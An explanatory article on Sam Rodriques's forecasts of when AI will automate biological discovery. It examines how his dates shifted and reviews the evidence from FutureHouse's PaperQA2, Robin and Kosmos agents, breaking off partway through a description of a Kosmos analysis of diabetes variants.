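# Sam Rodriques's forecasts of when AI will automate scientific discovery

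## Who Sam Rodriques is and why he wants to automate biology

Sam Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who runs FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, and Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of it. Both are building what he calls an "AI scientist" for biology, an AI system that carries out several stages of research itself, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses and analysing data. He has publicly estimated when such systems will generate most good hypotheses, when one will make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, when robots will work in laboratories and how long cures for diseases will take. These estimates are based on his view of why biology moves slowly, much of which he had put in writing before FutureHouse existed.

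### Career and interests

Rodriques received his PhD in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Samuel Rodriques*. He worked there in the laboratory of the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, and Edison Scientific credits him with inventions in brain mapping, gene therapy, nanofabrication and transcriptomics, the measurement of which genes are active in a tissue. He traces the idea for FutureHouse to those years. In MIT's profile *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025), he recalled his impression that even if scientists already had all the information needed to explain the brain, they would not know it, because "nobody has time to read all the literature". He also thought they could not assemble it into a theory even if they did read it.

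The last chapter of his thesis was about new kinds of large research collaboration. He also proposed the "focused research organisation", a temporary nonprofit team that builds one tool or dataset too big for a university laboratory. Some governments and philanthropic funders have since adopted the model. *Sam Rodriques*, his page at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, lists problems he finds interesting, including regrowing limbs, putting people into hibernation and iterating on new therapies ten times faster. The last problem on the list is how to achieve any of this within his lifetime.

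In 2020 he took a post at the Francis Crick Institute in London, where he ran the Applied Biotechnology Lab with almost $1 million a year in core support. In *Why I Left European Science*, Rodriques (2025) praised the institute's leaders and facilities but complained that European science suffered from scarce funding, red tape and, worst of all, a culture that penalised ambition. He once arrived on a Friday afternoon with samples ready for sequencing and saw a suitable machine idle, but staff told him to submit a form, which they would process the week after next. He founded FutureHouse in the second half of 2023, moved to San Francisco, and gave up the Crick post in April 2025.

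The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded Rodriques that language models could eventually generate scientific insights on their own. Around then he met Andrew White, a computational chemist at the University of Rochester who had early access to GPT-4. White was one of the main architects of ChemCrow, an agent that could design and carry out chemical reactions. (An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as search, code and databases, over many steps to complete a task.) The two founded FutureHouse, funded mainly by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It launched on 1 November 2023, and Bloomberg Law covered the plan that day in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023). In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) gave the laboratory a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous" AIs for research, meaning systems that do parts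 of the work unaided while people choose goals, run experiments or check results. He picked biology because he expected it to do more for humanity in the coming decades than any other science, through medicine, food security and climate.

Edison Scientific followed on 5 November 2025. *Announcing Edison Scientific* (Rodriques and White, 2025) says that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had by then enquired about the agents. The founders thought that payment systems and customer support were a poor use of philanthropic money. They kept control of both organisations "for the time being", with rules against self-dealing. Six weeks later, *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025) announced a $70 million seed round led by Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed biotech investor. Edison charges for Kosmos, its main AI scientist. It has announced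 a partnership with the drug company Incyte, and *Edison Scientific*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify, records an agreement with Pfizer dated 29 October 2026.

Rodriques therefore has a commercial interest in his forecasts. If investors and drug companies believe that AI scientists will soon do most of the thinking in biology, Edison can raise money, hire and sell more easily. He made his earlier forecasts as head of a nonprofit, when he had to persuade a donor and recruits but had no product to sell.

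### The stages of a biology project

A forecast that AI will "automate biology" can mean very different things depending on which part of the work AI takes over. One of Rodriques's own examples of a real discovery helps to separate the parts. Researchers found that melanoma (skin cancer) cells in mice release a lipid, a fatty molecule, that stops immune cells called monocytes from activating CD8+ T cells, the immune cells that kill tumour cells. Simplified a good deal, a project with that result might go like this:

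1. Reading (cognitive). A researcher goes through papers on melanoma and immunity and notices that T cells often fail to attack a tumour for no reason that anyone has established.
2. Hypothesis (cognitive). Perhaps the tumour releases something that disables the monocytes, so that the T cells never receive the signal to attack.
3. Experimental plan (cognitive). The researcher decides to bathe monocytes in fluid from melanoma cultures, keep other monocytes in plain fluid for comparison, add T cells to both and count how many become active. A test in mice is to follow.
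4. Experiment (physical). Someone grows the cells, mixes them, treats the mice, collects samples and runs the instruments. The cells and the mice grow at their own pace.
5. Analysis (cognitive). The researcher turns the instrument readings into numbers, compares the two groups and works out which substance in the fluid differs between them.
6. Conclusion (cognitive). The researcher judges whether the lipid really explains the result or whether something else in the fluid might, then either writes a paper or returns to the hypothesis.

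Cognitive work covers everything that needs no physical handling. The physical part takes place in a wet lab, a laboratory for experiments on cells, tissues, chemicals or animals. Five of the six stages are cognitive, but one slow experiment can take longer than all the reading and analysis together. Projects also go through the stages more than once. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that cover much the same sequence and describes the stages as linked by repeated feedback, with each new result informing the next decision. Each repetition requires wet-lab work, and so does much of validation, the checking of a proposed finding by new experiments or independent analysis.

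Rodriques told the magazine Freethink that nobody can claim to do biology without testing hypotheses in the laboratory, and that current AI is much better suited to forming hypotheses, searching the literature and analyzing data than to wet-lab work. For this reason, FutureHouse has kept a wet lab. According to Asimov Press' *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, FutureHouse also has ambitions for humanoid robots that could one day run whole experiments.

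FutureHouse has also published a test for when its goal has been met. To pass, a system must take a "quest" from people, such as working out how the brain functions, then come up with hypotheses, run experiments, analyse the data and write the paper. A system that did all the cognitive work but left the physical lab work to people would fail, at least on a strict reading. Rodriques often calls such systems "AI scientists" too, so the term covers both the goal and the partial versions that already exist.

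### Why he thinks biology is slow

In 2022, before FutureHouse, Rodriques published the essay "Why is progress in biology so slow?" It was mainly about research that leads to treatments, and it covered speed, knowledge and talent. In the part on knowledge, he attacks the biomedical literature. *Language Models and future progress in biology* (2022), on the blog New Savanna, reproduces most of that part.

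Rodriques's mildest complaint about the literature was that nobody can condense it into textbooks, because every disease, gene, organism and cell type is a separate challenge. He also called it "unreliable by commission", because some published results are false, invented by trainees or professors desperate to publish. He considered it even worse that papers are "unreliable by omission", meaning that they leave out details a reader would need. A team might report a general method for steering nanoparticles to cells that carry a chosen receptor protein, show that it works for two well-known receptors, and never mention that it failed for 20 others. The omission can also be innocent, as when a laboratory doesn't report that its method works only above 50% relative humidity because nobody there noticed.

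He concluded that a scientist has to repeat an experiment to learn whether it really works, and usually has to work with a technique for about six months to learn its limits. He thought language models would soon solve the problem of summary and give every laboratory the equivalent of an expert in all of biology, but that they could do much less about the unreliability. Until laboratories had "fully parameterized" automation (roughly, machines that control and record every condition of an experiment), he expected AI to be better at suggesting experiments and interpreting results than at drawing conclusions from existing papers.

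Of the problems the essay describes, only the difficulty of summarizing the literature is purely cognitive, in the melanoma project's terms. A fast enough reader can cope with too many papers, but reading can't recover a failed test that nobody reported, so someone has to repeat it in the lab. The essay therefore gives a reason to automate the reading of papers and also a reason to expect limited returns from it.

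In the launch statement of November 2023, Rodriques wrote that the fundamental bottleneck in biology was "not just data or computational power, but human effort, too". He argued that biologists could already test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in one experiment, and that software could design thousands of proteins in parallel. But no scientist had time to think up tens of thousands of hypotheses one by one, or to read the thousands of biology papers that appear each day. If machines took over that effort, he believed, each scientist could run 10 or 100 times as many experiments and analyses within ten years. He made a similar argument in a June 2026 announcement carried by Fortune (2026), saying that "time, talent, and resources" limit how much small biotech companies can discover.

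How far this diagnosis holds depends on whether good ideas or the means of testing them are scarcer. In the large parallel experiments Rodriques has in mind, ideas may well be scarcer, but many questions do not fit that format. Showing that a lipid blinds the immune system of a living mouse takes mice, and most of a thousand further hypotheses about the same tumour would have to wait to be tested. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often as soon as another program has produced it. Each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Rodriques's own years in London also show the limits of better ideas, since the sequencing machine stood idle because a form had not been processed, and an AI that had read every paper would not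 have shortened the delay.

Removing the effort bottleneck would therefore speed up some kinds of biology far more than others. This doesn't refute Rodriques's claim about effort, which he qualified with the words "not just" and "too".

### The bet on natural language

Many researchers who apply AI to biology work on foundation models, large models trained on one broad kind of data. Some of these learn from DNA or protein sequences, while "virtual cell" models learn to predict how a cell will change when exposed to a chemical. Rodriques chose to build on language models like those behind ChatGPT, and explained why in *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology* (2025).

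He began with three recent papers from the contents pages of leading journals and asked whether any foundation model could have produced them. One was the melanoma study, and another concerned a long noncoding RNA, a molecule that is copied from DNA but does not code for a protein. In mice, this RNA changes how DNA folds in nerve cells, which switches on genes involved in learning. Rodriques accepted that a foundation model might pick out the RNA as important, but he did not see how it would connect the RNA to the folding.

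He sees the difficulty as one of format. A protein model takes in and puts out protein sequences. A virtual cell model takes in a cell state and a chemical and puts out a new cell state. Neither can represent an RNA that refolds DNA. An engineer could build a model that combined RNA levels with the shape of the genome, but it couldn't represent a tumour's lipid acting on monocytes. Every discovery might need its own format. Apart from natural language, the only general format would be an atom-by-atom simulation of the entire organism, and nobody can yet fully simulate a single cell. Scientists already state all of these findings in ordinary sentences, so he concludes that language is the only medium both structured enough for machine learning and flexible enough for biology.

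He would keep the specialised models as tools for a language agent. The agent would reason in words and, much as a biologist does, call on AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape or on BLAST to compare DNA sequences. He also expects good results from training a model on language and biological data together, provided the structured data do not narrow what the model can represent.

The argument is persuasive about how to express a discovery but weaker on how to make one. People can write "this lipid stops monocytes from activating T cells" in English, but that does not show that a system trained largely on text could have discovered it. Rodriques's case against the alternatives also rests partly on what he can and cannot imagine them doing. His choice of examples helps him too, because journal articles report mechanisms, which people explain in words. A better enzyme or a tighter-binding antibody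 is a sequence, and he grants that protein models are useful there.

His 2022 essay raises a harder problem. If papers leave out failures and crucial conditions, an AI that learns biology by reading them will have the same gaps. A model trained on raw measurements at least avoids this selective reporting. FutureHouse has responded by giving its agents data as well as text. Rodriques told MIT that the agents would soon use the raw data behind published papers to check whether the papers' conclusions hold up. This can expose a faulty analysis, but it cannot recover the results for the 20 receptors if the laboratory never released them.

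### The Challenge Book

FutureHouse needed a way to measure its progress. Earlier AI systems had trained on Go and StarCraft, which have rules and a winner. Rodriques wrote in the launch statement that science has "no rules, no rewards, and no manual", and the nearest thing to a score is the judgement of scientists working on real projects. So the staff kept a "Challenge Book" of specific tasks that an AI scientist should be able to do. In the same month, he told Endpoints News about a habit that would fill such a book, in *Backed by ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt, a new nonprofit*. Whenever a chore makes a researcher think "there should really be an AI that can do this for me", the researcher writes it down.

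The statement gave two examples. The mundane one was designing primers to move the gene for mScarlet, a red fluorescent protein, into a particular ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start and stop. A trained student can design them by following known rules, though one wrong letter may ruin the experiment. The harder example was a question: "This cell isn't clustering with the other cells in my dataset. Why not?" Software groups cells by which genes they use, and an outlier might be a rare cell type, a dying cell, two cells stuck together or a fault in the measurement. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know both the biology and how the instrument goes wrong.

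Rodriques wrote in November 2023 that AI systems could not complete "even the simplest tasks" in the book. He added that ChemCrow and similar work over the previous six months had made it obvious that AI systems would soon be able to. His statement is the natural baseline for measuring later progress, but a rough one, because it included no scores and FutureHouse had written the test itself. Both sample tasks are also cognitive. The first ends with designing the primers, before anyone has to order the DNA and put it into a cell.

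## What he has predicted, and how the dates moved

Rodriques has been predicting when research will be automated since the day FutureHouse launched. Some of his predictions appear in his own announcements and others in interviews, chiefly Freethink's *Can we automate science?* (2024), an October 2025 Nature article that Scientific American reprinted as *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, and *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. His deadlines have mostly moved closer, but he was often forecasting different events, so some of the movement is only apparent.

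| Date | Where | What he predicted | By when | How sure he sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | FutureHouse launch | Semi-autonomous AI for research, with every scientist able to do 10 or 100 times more experiments and analyses | Ten years, so about 2033 | "We believe" |
| 2024 | Recalled on Hard Fork in December 2025 | Agents generate most of the high-quality hypotheses in science | 2026, or maybe 2027 | Thought he was exaggerating |
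| Late 2024 | Freethink | "Really high-quality discoveries" | Two to three years, so 2026 or 2027 | "Could" |
| Late 2024 | Freethink | AIs make Nobel Prize-winning discoveries | "Within 26 years", so by 2050 | "Reasonably confident" |
| October 2025 | Nature | AI makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel | 2030 | "At the latest" |
| November 2025 | Edison launch | The AI scientist he had described in 2023 | No date | "Feels immediately within reach" |
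| December 2025 | Hard Fork | Agents generate most of the high-quality hypotheses | 2027; 2026 would be ambitious | "It may be real" |

### Research agents

Rodriques changed his mind most clearly about how long it would take to build research agents. At Edison's launch in November 2025, Rodriques and White recalled that two years earlier they had expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research "even semiautonomously, let alone autonomously". They wrote that they had moved much faster because nearly everything they tried had "just worked", which surprised them after wet-lab biology. Rodriques also adapted the saying that people overestimate what they can do in two years and underestimate what they can do in ten. He thought that with AI, people may overestimate what they can do in six months and underestimate what they can do in two years.

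His interviews show the same change. In late 2024 he told Freethink that language models "aren't very good at coming up with ideas right now". He said their ideas were better than those of a person off the street but probably not as good as an expert's. By March 2025 he told Asimov Press that the models were "exceptionally good at both hypothesis generation and drawing conclusions", and that his team had been surprised by how easy the cognitive work was. FutureHouse had released PaperQA2 in 2024, and Robin and Kosmos followed in 2025, so his own systems were improving as he revised his estimates.

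The change may be smaller than the two founders remember. The 2023 launch statement described a ten-year mission, which is looser than a forecast that the work would take ten years. In the same statement, Rodriques wrote that "all of the key components and capabilities" of an AI scientist could already be built. If he believed that, he can't have thought semi-autonomous agents were far off. The tasks that "just worked" were cognitive ones, such as searching the literature and analysing data. Success there is good evidence about other cognitive tasks but much weaker evidence about physical ones.

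It is also unclear how much of the 2023 vision he now thinks is within reach. He had forecast that every scientist would be able to do 10 or 100 times more "experiments and analyses", but the two can grow at very different rates. A laboratory that runs ten experiments a year and analyses each one once could use a good agent to analyse each of them 100 times. Its combined total would rise from 20 to 1,010, about fiftyfold, without one extra experiment. The forecast would have come true for that laboratory if experiments and analyses are counted together, but not if only experiments count. Rodriques did not say how to count, and he was forecasting what scientists would be able to do, which is harder to observe than what they do.

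The meaning of "autonomous" has shifted too. In 2023 the goal was a semi-autonomous system. On the day Edison launched, Rodriques announced on Bluesky that Kosmos makes "fully autonomous scientific discoveries at scale by analyzing datasets and literature". That last phrase narrows the claim considerably. On Hard Fork he divided science into deciding what data to gather, gathering them and drawing conclusions, and he placed Kosmos at the last step. A scientist still supplies the dataset and research objective and checks the results. By the 2023 definition, Kosmos is semi-autonomous, even if it needs little help during a run.

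FutureHouse acknowledges that people use "AI scientist" loosely, sometimes for any system that automates part of research. Its *What is an AI Scientist?* defines the term more strictly, as a system that takes a broad question and autonomously generates hypotheses, designs experiments, analyses data and produces new discoveries. That definition omits running the experiments, which FutureHouse's "quest" test included. A company could therefore claim to have built an AI scientist under one FutureHouse definition while failing the other. Outside FutureHouse, Guo and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy in December 2026 because they found that the field had no unified one.

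### Most of the good hypotheses

On Hard Fork, Rodriques recalled telling people in 2024 that by 2026, or maybe 2027, agents like FutureHouse's would generate most of the scientific community's high-quality hypotheses. He admitted that he had thought he was overhyping it and had wanted some hype. By December 2025, he thought the forecast "may be real". He called 2026 ambitious, because it would take a huge leap, and settled on 2027.

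The date therefore slipped a little while his confidence rose. Both forecasts describe nearly the same event, so this is a real revision, though the earlier one comes only from his memory of what he used to say. His remark about hype matters more for reading the rest of the table. To his credit, he volunteered that at least once he tried to attract attention by giving a date he thought was too early. That is a reason to discount his bolder forecasts somewhat, particularly those he made while raising money.

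No agreed measure exists for this forecast. Checking it would require counting the world's hypotheses, deciding which are good and working out who or what produced each one. The result would depend heavily on volume. Suppose scientists propose one million hypotheses in a year, of which 10% are good, and agents propose ten million, of which 2% are good. The agents would then have generated 200,000 of the 300,000 good hypotheses, or two thirds, even though theirs were much worse on average and even if no laboratory ever tested one.

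The available figures do not help much. According to the Milken Institute's biography of Rodriques, Kosmos has produced more than 10,000 "novel scientific findings" since its launch, but there is no comparable total for human scientists, and the count does not measure quality. A finding from existing data also differs somewhat from a hypothesis about what a future experiment will show.

Counting only the hypotheses that scientists take seriously enough to test would be more useful, but it makes 2027 look very early, partly for a reason Rodriques gave himself. In the same Hard Fork interview, he described scientists as extremely conservative. Biologists often don't fully know why an experiment works, so they stick to the protocols they inherited, and he expected most laboratories to carry on as before for some time. Most of the ideas those laboratories test will presumably still come from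 people. His 2027 forecast is consistent with that expectation only if a minority of laboratories use agents so heavily that they outweigh the rest, or if untested hypotheses count. It would also be hard to assign credit for a hypothesis when a scientist asks an agent for 20 ideas and rewrites the best one.

### From 2050 to 2030

Rodriques's date for a Nobel-level discovery appears to have moved 20 years earlier in about a year. Most of that shift comes from how an interviewer worded the question. Freethink asked whether we could see a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist "by, say, 2050". Rodriques worked out that this left 26 years and said that AIs would be making such discoveries within that time. He was accepting the interviewer's deadline, and could have expected the discoveries much sooner.

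Other remarks in the interview suggest that he expected it well before 2050. He thought really high-quality discoveries were possible in two to three years, though he didn't define the phrase, which could cover anything from a solid paper to a new drug. He called the gap between the models' ideas and an expert's "a significant distance" but did not think it would be that bad. He thought the Nobel forecast could fail only if AI stopped improving and nobody could fix it. He said "we'll get there" even if scaling laws, the regular gains that models make from more data and computing power, continued far more slowly.

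He never gave a central estimate in 2024, so nobody can say by how many years it moved. He could have given the same answer to Freethink whether he then saw a 50% chance by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2050, or only a 10% chance by 2030. Saying "by 2030 at the latest" a year later would be a moderate change of mind if he had started at 50%, but an enormous one if he had started at 10%.

He did change how much room he left for things to go wrong. In 2024 he discussed the possibility of another "AI winter", in which language models prove too expensive, find no commercial use and lose their funding, and he thought the field would recover in time. A deadline of 2050 leaves time to recover from a winter of five or ten years, but a deadline of 2030 doesn't, so by October 2025 he had either stopped expecting a serious stall or stopped allowing for one.

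The event he was predicting also changed, from "Nobel Prize-winning discoveries" in 2024 to a discovery worthy of a Nobel in 2025. Committees often wait years or decades before they reward a result, so a worthy discovery made in 2030 might not win until 2045, if it wins at all. Scientific American points out that only living people, organisations and institutions can currently receive the prizes, and Rodriques had told Freethink that what wins is "up to some people in Sweden". He could therefore have predicted a date several years earlier just by no longer requiring the discovery to win the prize, without becoming more optimistic about AI.

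### Three waves

The 2030 forecast came with a description of three waves of AI in science. At the time of the Nature interview, most scientists who used AI were in the first wave, treating it as an assistant for specific tasks. In the second wave, AI gets better at developing and evaluating its own hypotheses by searching the literature and analysing data. James Zou of Stanford University had begun work of this kind. He and his colleagues gave a system a published paper on COVID-19 and the RNA data behind it. The system found that some types of immune cell in patients tend to swell when they die, a pattern not explored in the paper.

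In the third wave, which FutureHouse is aiming for, models ask their own questions and design and perform their own experiments without needing a human. Rodriques considers this inevitable. The article turns next to his Nobel forecast but quotes only a few words of it, so it is unclear whether he meant that a third-wave system would make the discovery. If he did, meeting the 2030 date also depends on laboratory robots, which he expected to lag well behind AI's reasoning. A second-wave system that found the answer in existing data, with people running the confirming experiments, could make the discovery sooner.

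One of the systems closest to the third wave so far works on brewer's yeast. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. The system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with "minimal human intervention". This is the automated cycle Rodriques has in mind, but yeast is single-celled and far easier for a machine to handle than a mouse.

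In 2026 Rodriques put more emphasis on AI helping scientists than on AI replacing them. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a sceptical essay written after Nature published the Robin paper, quotes him as saying that AI will "massively accelerate the pace of science". According to a summary on the news tracker PulseAugur, he wrote on X in May 2026 that AI will speed up research over the next five to ten years rather than replace scientists. The summary is someone else's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of his view. If it is accurate, scientists would keep their jobs until at least 2031, which is later than the year by which he expects AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery.

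The two views are compatible. Rodriques told Freethink that people would still decide where the money goes in a fully developed AI laboratory, because running the models is expensive. Some of FutureHouse's internal experiments already cost $100,000 in model use. The AI might propose five good directions, and a person would choose among them. But this arrangement would only partly match the third wave, in which the models pick their own questions.

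### Can a model find the next relativity?

Rodriques bases his case for Nobel-level discoveries by AI partly on the view that people overrate their own originality. When Freethink asked whether a language model could have invented the wheel, he replied that someone had probably first noticed how easily a flat object slides over tree branches. He also saw an advantage in the number of ideas a model could produce. If it could produce 100,000, he guessed, Einstein's idea that the speed of light is the same in all reference frames might have been among them. The model could then analyse them all and pick out the one that works.

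Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that the right idea would be on the list. He told Nature that AI systems learn about the world only through the data that people give them, and that without direct experience they will struggle to produce new questions. He pointed to cases where models predicted well without understanding. In one study, a model could predict how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the physical laws behind the orbit. Kambhampati accepts that AI can accelerate science, but he thinks it is hype to suggest that a machine could make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists.

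Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar case with an example from physics. The equations of electromagnetism implied waves that nobody had yet detected, and these became the basis of radio. A system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without ever discovering radio. Rodriques could answer that such a system only fits data, whereas a language model can state a strange idea in words, work out its consequences and suggest a test. That is a fair answer to the radio example, but a weaker reply to Kambhampati, who doubts that the model would come up with the question in the first place.

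Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, thinks an AI system will need "meta-reasoning", the ability to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning, to make a Nobel-worthy discovery. This would let it judge which experiments would be most informative and revise its theories when the results arrive. Gil has long worked on such methods and thinks language models have drawn attention away from them. If this continues, she expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain far off.

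Even a small error rate in sifting the ideas can make testing them expensive. If exactly one of the 100,000 ideas is right, and the model always recognises it but also wrongly approves 1% of the others, about 1,000 wrong ideas survive along with the right one. Rodriques told Hard Fork that a scientist typically spends $5,000 or $10,000 gathering the data from an experiment, so testing each survivor separately would cost between $5 million and $10 million. If the model wrongly approved only one idea in 10,000, about ten wrong ideas would survive and the cost would fall to roughly $100,000 at most. Generating more ideas raises this cost unless the filter also improves.

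Even $10 million would be cheap for a Nobel-worthy discovery, so the cost alone does not refute his argument. Time is a bigger problem when the tests need mice. Relativity is also a convenient example, because by 1905 physicists already had much of the evidence needed to judge Einstein's idea, and a model could have checked it largely by reasoning.

Mathematics is an even easier case. Zitnik notes that methods that generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Kambhampati's objection looks weaker there, because the programs made this progress without any experience of the world. In biomedicine, according to Zitnik, a system has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, and examples of the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis are still often anecdotal.

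Rodriques accepts much of this. He told Freethink that science has an "oracle", the experiment, and that a model trained on a simulated laboratory would end up learning the simulator. On Hard Fork he said people should not expect a future GPT to tell them how to cure Alzheimer's, because he did not think enough was known to work out a cure, even with infinite intelligence. Yet two months earlier he had named Alzheimer's, along with Parkinson's and materials science, among the most promising areas for a breakthrough. A breakthrough in Alzheimer's would therefore require new evidence first, and at the end of 2025 his deadline left five years to gather it.

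His date is early even among people who share his general view. Ross King of the University of Cambridge helps organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016. Its goal is an AI system that can make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2050. King told Nature that AI systems will almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes and that "the question is if it will take 50 years or 10". Ten years from that interview is 2035, so King's optimistic case is five years after the latest date Rodriques allows.

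The Nobel forecast is easier to judge than the one about hypotheses, because there are at least some criteria for it. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for a discovery that is useful, has a large impact and makes further understanding possible. The Nobel Turing Challenge also requires the AI to have worked "fully or highly autonomously". This rules out AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 chemistry prize for building the system, not for a discovery it had made by itself. But it takes time to see a discovery's impact and the later work it leads to, so if an AI makes such a discovery by the end of 2030, scientists may need several more years to agree that it deserved a Nobel.

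## What his agents and outside tests show about AI reasoning in biology

FutureHouse and Edison have published three systems that show how much of the cognitive work of biology AI can now do. PaperQA2 searches the literature, Robin also plans experiments and analyses the results, and Kosmos works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. They are the main evidence behind Rodriques's forecast that agents will soon generate most good hypotheses. All three did well in their makers' own tests. Outside tests of research agents are less encouraging, but the most demanding ones cover AI research, not biology.

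### PaperQA2

PaperQA2 answers a question by searching for papers, ranking passages from them, summarising the best ones and writing an answer with citations. It can also follow citations from a useful paper to others, and search again if the first attempt finds too little. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. They compared it with nine people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science. The participants had about a week and free use of the internet, and were offered $3 to $12 per question.

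PaperQA2 declined to answer about 22% of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the experts. Out of all the questions, including those it declined, it got 66.0% right and the experts got 67.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it gave fewer wrong answers than they did.

The team also had PaperQA2 write articles about 240 human genes and compared them with the Wikipedia articles on the same genes. Each PaperQA2 article cost about $4.50 and took about eight minutes. Experts graded 375 statements without knowing whether each came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia. Among statements with citations, the cited source supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. The comparison was fair, but a Wikipedia article is easier to beat than a specialist's review article.

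### Robin and a drug for blindness

Robin's one detailed case concerns dry macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, engulfs worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of the disease and ran the experiments it proposed.

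| Stage | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reviewed 151 papers, ranked ten disease mechanisms and chose to make the cells swallow more | Named the disease |
| Drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 existing candidates | Took the top five into the lab |
| First test | Suggested the type of experiment | Swapped the suggested test material for fluorescent beads, which were available, and ran it |
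| Analysis | Found that a compound called Y-27632 worked | Uploaded the data and wrote the analysis instructions |
| Follow-up | Proposed measuring gene activity and found a threefold rise in a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells | Ran the experiment and prepared the sequencing data |
| Second round | Proposed new drugs and found that ripasudil did best | Tested ten of them |

Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, wrote that people ran the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". That claim is a little too strong, because Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's analysis agent relied heavily on instructions written by experts. They also replaced the free-running agent with a fixed script after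 noticing that Robin almost always used its tools in the same order.

The size of ripasudil's effect is also in doubt. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found 1.75-fold. The two methods were similar except that the human also subtracted background signal, which was minimal and so does not explain the gap. Both analyses show the drug working, but the size of the effect would matter to a scientist deciding whether to spend money on it.

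The idea was also a modest step from earlier work. One of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells to swallow more. Robin connected this with dry macular degeneration and then found a related drug that doctors already use in the eye. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers agreed that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the startling move with which the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. When people called the finding obvious in retrospect, White answered that it would help patients in the end.

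Nature published the work in May 2026, with a further test in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001. KL001 acts on the cells' daily rhythm, and nobody has yet given it to a person. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. So far, Robin has shown that an AI system can choose a sensible laboratory test and find a drug that passes it, but it is unknown whether the drug protects anyone's sight.

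### Kosmos

Earlier agents lost track of their task after a limited number of steps. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "structured world model", a shared store of what the system has learned. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks that involve reading papers or analysing data, adds summaries of the results to the store, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or a piece of analysis.

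The team presented seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings by human researchers: how metabolism changes in the brains of cooled mice, how humidity ruins a type of solar cell during manufacture, and what mathematical pattern nerve-cell connections follow in several species. The paper reporting the last finding was old enough to have been in the models' training data, so the team repeated the run with older models and got the same result.

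Edison counts the other four as new contributions, but Mitchener and colleagues describe two of them as additional support for existing discoveries and one as a new method of analysis. In one of the supporting cases, on a protein that may protect against heart scarring, the team told Kosmos which software to use, and human analysts independently reached the same main result. Only the seventh was a discovery that the scientists who owned the data had missed. Kosmos found that nerve cells in a region hit early by Alzheimer's disease lose certain proteins with age, which could expose an "eat me" signal on their surface and lead immune cells to destroy them. The team found the same trend in other mouse data and a comparable one in human data. The team was still testing the idea in the wet lab when Edison announced Kosmos.

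The result Rodriques chose to describe on Hard Fork was about type 2 diabetes. Geneticists know of thousands of variants, small differences in DNA between people, that go with a higher or lower risk of the disease, but they seldom know why. The team gave Kosmos a table of data on 7,925 variants and asked for mechanisms behind the protective ones. Kosmos invented its own score for ranking them:

score = P × (1 + C + E)

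P is the probability that the variant itself causes the effect, rather than a nearby variant inherited with it. C counts how many of three kinds of measurement agree with the variant's effect on risk: how open the DNA is, how active the gene is and how much protein it makes. E adds at most two points for signs that the variant changes where a regulatory protein attaches. The variant rs9379084 received the highest possible score, 1 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 6.

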